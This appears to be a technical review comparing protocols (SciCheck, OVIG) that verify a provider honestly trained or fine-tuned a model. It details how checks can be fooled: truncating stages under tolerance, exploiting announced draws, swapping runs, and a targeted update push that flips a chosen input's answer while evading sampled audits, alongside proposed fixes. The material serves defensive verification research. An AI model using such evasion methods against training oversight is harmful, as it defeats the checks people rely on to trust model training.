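The largest discrepancy came from the convolutional network, where 22 of the 45 runs with 10% invented passed. Each of those runs had 83 stages, nine of them wholly or partly invented, so ten draws should miss all nine about 30% of the time. The draws missed all nine in 21 runs, or 47%. If the draws were independent, the probability of a count that high would be about 1%. The experiment included nine such measurements, so one outlier of this size is not very surprising.

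The remaining run is more worrying, because the verifier drew a false stage and accepted it. The prover had stopped training 35 steps into that stage, so the error was 0.58 instead of 1, below the verifier's tolerance of 0.65. If other stages behave similarly, a prover could skip the last 15 steps of every stage, save 30% of the computation and pass any number of this verifier's checks. The catch probability κ, which is taken to be 1 in the sampling formula, would be zero for this kind of cheating.

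The tolerance for the convolutional network ranged from 0.05 to 0.84, depending on the verifier's run, because the software for convolutions does not give the same bits each time. A tolerance of 0.84 means that an honest repetition missed by 8.4% of the distance moved. The tolerance was also sometimes too tight, and stage checks rejected 3% of the honest convolutional runs. Three of these rejections were in the middle-sized version, and there were none when Nguyen and colleagues trained new runs for the verifiers.

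They propose calibrating on several runs instead of one. This should reduce false rejections, but as long as the rule uses the largest error, more runs can raise the tolerance but never lower it. Deterministic software on matching machines would make a tolerance unnecessary, but it slows training. For a model with 7 billion weights, Xia and colleagues measured a 13% to 50% increase in training time, with the largest for long texts.

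### A cheap check with an expensive reference run

Nguyen and colleagues report these averages for the versions with 300,000 weights:

| | Particle physics | Cats and dogs | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model again | 24.8 s | 7.0 s | 6.2 s |
| Whole verification | 51.6 s | 12.0 s | 14.6 s |
| Repeating ten stages | 0.38 s | 0.88 s | 0.34 s |
| Storage with every checkpoint kept | 2,312 MB | 292 MB | 697 MB |
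| Peak storage with deletion after each epoch | 140 MB | 60 MB | 74 MB |

Across all sizes, repeating ten stages took less than 1.5 seconds, and deleting records after each epoch reduced storage by a factor of 5 to 17. But the whole verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as retraining, because the verifier's reference run has as many steps as the prover's. Nguyen and colleagues argue that retraining alone can't show whether the prover's run was honest, since two honest runs with different random choices end at different weights.

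Most of that time goes to the statistical check, which added little to the stage checks in these tests. Setting the tolerance only requires repeating some honest stages, so a verifier could probably train a much shorter reference run, or use the time to check more stages. Catching 95% of runs in which 10% of the stages are invented takes 29 checks, or between one and four seconds.

### Gaps in the draw and in the chain of stages

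Ten checks find a single altered stage only 12% of the time for the convolutional network, which has 83 stages per run, and 1.5% of the time for the particle-physics network, which has about 660.

Xia and colleagues tried to improve such odds by directing more of the checks to steps whose reported losses or weight changes ranked as unusual. They altered five steps in runs of 200 and calculated how many checks gave a 90% chance of drawing at least one of them. When the prover had quadrupled the learning rate, 19 checks were enough, compared with 74 in a uniform draw. When the prover had skipped updates, the rankings missed all five steps in two runs out of three, and 92 checks were needed. The prover also reports the losses and weight changes itself, so it can smooth them.

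SciCheck has another gap if the verifier announces the drawn stages after each epoch, because the prover can count them. Once all ten have appeared, the prover knows that nobody will check the rest of the run. The tenth draw falls 91% of the way through on average, so the prover could fabricate most of the last 9%. The verifier could fix this by announcing the draws only after the prover has committed the whole run, but the prover would then have to keep every checkpoint.

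Nguyen and colleagues suggest checking each stage independently with a fixed probability, so that past draws reveal nothing about later ones. For the convolutional network, a probability of 10/83 gives ten checks on average. A run with nine false stages then passes with probability

(1 − 10/83)⁹ ≈ 31%

This is barely worse than the 30% for exactly ten checks. The prover can still delete the unneeded records after each epoch.

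SciCheck as described also does not require each stage to start where the previous one ended, so a prover could commit to the stages of one honest run and deliver the model from another. The proposed fix is to check, using only the hashes, that the end of each stage matches the start of the next and that the end of the last stage matches the delivered model. Another proposal is to recompute the reported statistics for every repeated stage, which would tie at least some of them to real computation.

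Neither these remedies nor the shared record has been implemented. In the experiments, the software drew the stages at the start of each run, which made no difference because the simulated provers ignored the draw. They filled skipped stages with copies of one checkpoint, which gives an error of 1 and is easy to catch. Nguyen and colleagues did not test the forgeries that defeated the 2021 protocol, and they leave dishonest verifiers to future work.

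### OVIG: comparing gradients instead of weights

*OVIG* is for owners who pay a provider to fine-tune a model. The owner publishes the starting model, the data and all settings, including the seeds and the data order, so honest repetitions differ only because of rounding.

In OVIG, the prover saves the training state at every stage boundary and posts one Merkle root for the ordered list of states and another for the final model. Neighbouring stages share a saved state, the first state must match the owner's model, and the last must match the delivered model, so OVIG has the links that SciCheck lacks. A hash of the two roots and a public random number published after the roots determines which stages are checked. A committee (five members in the cost estimates) reruns these stages, which are a fixed share of the total, and decides by majority.

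After repeating a stage, a committee member has two sets of final weights, its own and the prover's. It calculates the gradient of the loss at both, using the same batch and machine, and compares the two gradients entry by entry.

When one weight differs slightly, the gradient differs by roughly the curvature of the loss times that difference. Suppose two weights are each off by 0.01, and the curvature is 10 for the first and 0.1 for the second. The gradient then differs by 0.1 for the first and 0.001 for the second. Comparing gradients therefore emphasizes the error that affects the loss more, while the distance between weights counts both errors equally.

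In OVIG, the committee also sorts the differences and checks 23 percentiles, from the 1st to the largest value, each against its own tolerance. It does this for absolute differences and again for differences relative to the size of the gradient. A single distance would not show how the differences are distributed, since it is 0.1 whether 10,000 entries each differ by 0.001 or one entry differs by 0.1 and the others match.

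Calibration sets these tolerances before the prover starts by rerunning honest stages on different types of GPU. It takes the largest difference seen for each entry, computes the percentiles of these differences and multiplies them by three. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) had already used measured percentiles to check the outputs of finished models, one operation at a time. For language models, its measured tolerances were 100 to 1,000 times tighter than limits calculated from worst-case rounding. Attacks succeeded up to 2.4% of the time against the calculated limits and never against the measured ones.

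| | SciCheck | OVIG |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices in training | Prover makes and records them | Owner fixes them in advance |
| Who checks | One colleague | A committee with an honest majority |
| What the verifier compares | Distance between weights, relative to the movement | Percentiles of gradient differences |
| Source of the tolerance | Ten times the largest error in the verifier's own run | Three times the differences measured on up to ten types of GPU |
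| Weights trained in the tests | 100,000 to 500,000 | About 25 million in the main tests of a language model |

### How often OVIG rejects honest work

The *OVIG* experiments used Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion weights, and three smaller models for images and text. Only selected parts of each model were trained. In Qwen3-4B, the trained part was usually one matrix with 24.9 million weights, though one test of honest training trained about a billion weights.

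Tolerances measured on the first 100 steps, before tripling, rejected at most 0.433% of the next 3,000 honest steps. Early steps have larger errors than later ones, so a short calibration at the start gives a cautious tolerance. The tripled tolerances rejected at most 0.1% of honest stages on GPUs and input lengths other than those used for calibration. Tolerances measured on a set of mathematics problems rejected 1.1% of stages from a general instruction data set.

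These rates apply to one stage. An audit of 25 stages would reject 2.5% of honest runs if the per-stage rate is 0.1%, and 24% if it is 1.1%, unless the majority vote corrects some of the errors. The paper's deposit calculation assumes that a whole audit rejects only 0.5% of honest runs. An owner should therefore calibrate on the data that the prover will use, and repeat a failed stage before imposing a penalty.

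### Which changes OVIG detects

The designers simulated four ways to cheat: dropping a tenth of each batch, reusing an old gradient, computing at lower precision, and altering the input data. OVIG rejected every affected stage and no honest stages in all four models. For single-step stages, the gradient differences were typically between about 700 and 2 million times the tolerance.

A harder test added a small push to each update, towards a wrong answer for a chosen input. The attacker picked inputs on which the model was least certain and looked for the strongest push that would pass. Without any check, the attack succeeded for 86% of the inputs on Qwen3-4B, and under OVIG for none. A tolerance on the distance between weights, as in the 2021 protocol, became less effective as stages grew longer:

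| Steps per stage | Success on Qwen3-4B, weight distance | Success on Qwen3-4B, OVIG |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 5% | 0% |
| 100 | 13% | 0% |
| 400 | 31% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 0% |

SciCheck may also be vulnerable to this kind of attack, because it too relies on a single distance and allows a tenfold margin. Dividing the distance by the movement of the weights may help, but Nguyen and colleagues did not test such an attack.

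OVIG claims only to detect changes that show up in the gradient, and the committee checks the gradient on one batch per stage. The published task determines that batch, so the prover knows it in advance and could search for weight changes that hardly affect its gradient. The simulated attacker adjusted the strength of a push in a given direction and did not search for such changes. Choosing the batch at random after the prover has committed would make the search much harder.

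### OVIG's overhead and the price of one false stage

For a run of a million steps in stages of 2,000, *OVIG* reports that checking 5% of the stages adds 14.3% to the computation, not counting calibration. Five committee members who each repeat 5% of the steps repeat 25% in total, so the 14.3% figure holds only if a repeated step takes little more than half as long as an original one. An owner would be wise to plan for 25% more computation.

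The prover stores 46.5 GiB, compared with 90.6 TiB if it saved every step, and sends each committee member about 4.5 GiB. These amounts are small because only 24.9 million weights change. Training all 4 billion weights would require 8 TB for the 501 saved states, at 16 GB each. These figures assume plain stochastic gradient descent. With AdamW, each state would be three times as large.

The 0% success rates apply only to stages that the committee repeats. In a separate test with runs of 10,000 steps, altering the updates in 100 steps changed the model's answer for a chosen input. This worked for all ten inputs tried on each of two models, while overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points. Those 100 steps fit within one 2,000-step stage, and a committee that repeats 25 of 500 stages misses that stage 95% of the time.

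OVIG relies on a deposit to deter such a prover. Let p be the chance of detection, η the chance of rejecting an honest run, R the reward and V the prover's private gain from a successful change. The deposit must satisfy

deposit > (computation saved + (1 − p) · V) / (p − η) − R

The paper recommends a deposit of about $493 when the committee checks 5% of the stages and $2,436 when it checks 1%. At the paper's own hours and prices, the training costs roughly $23, so a $493 deposit is enough if the prover gains about that much from one false stage. For a prover who would gain $1,000, the formula with p = 5% and η = 0.5% requires about $21,000 minus the reward.
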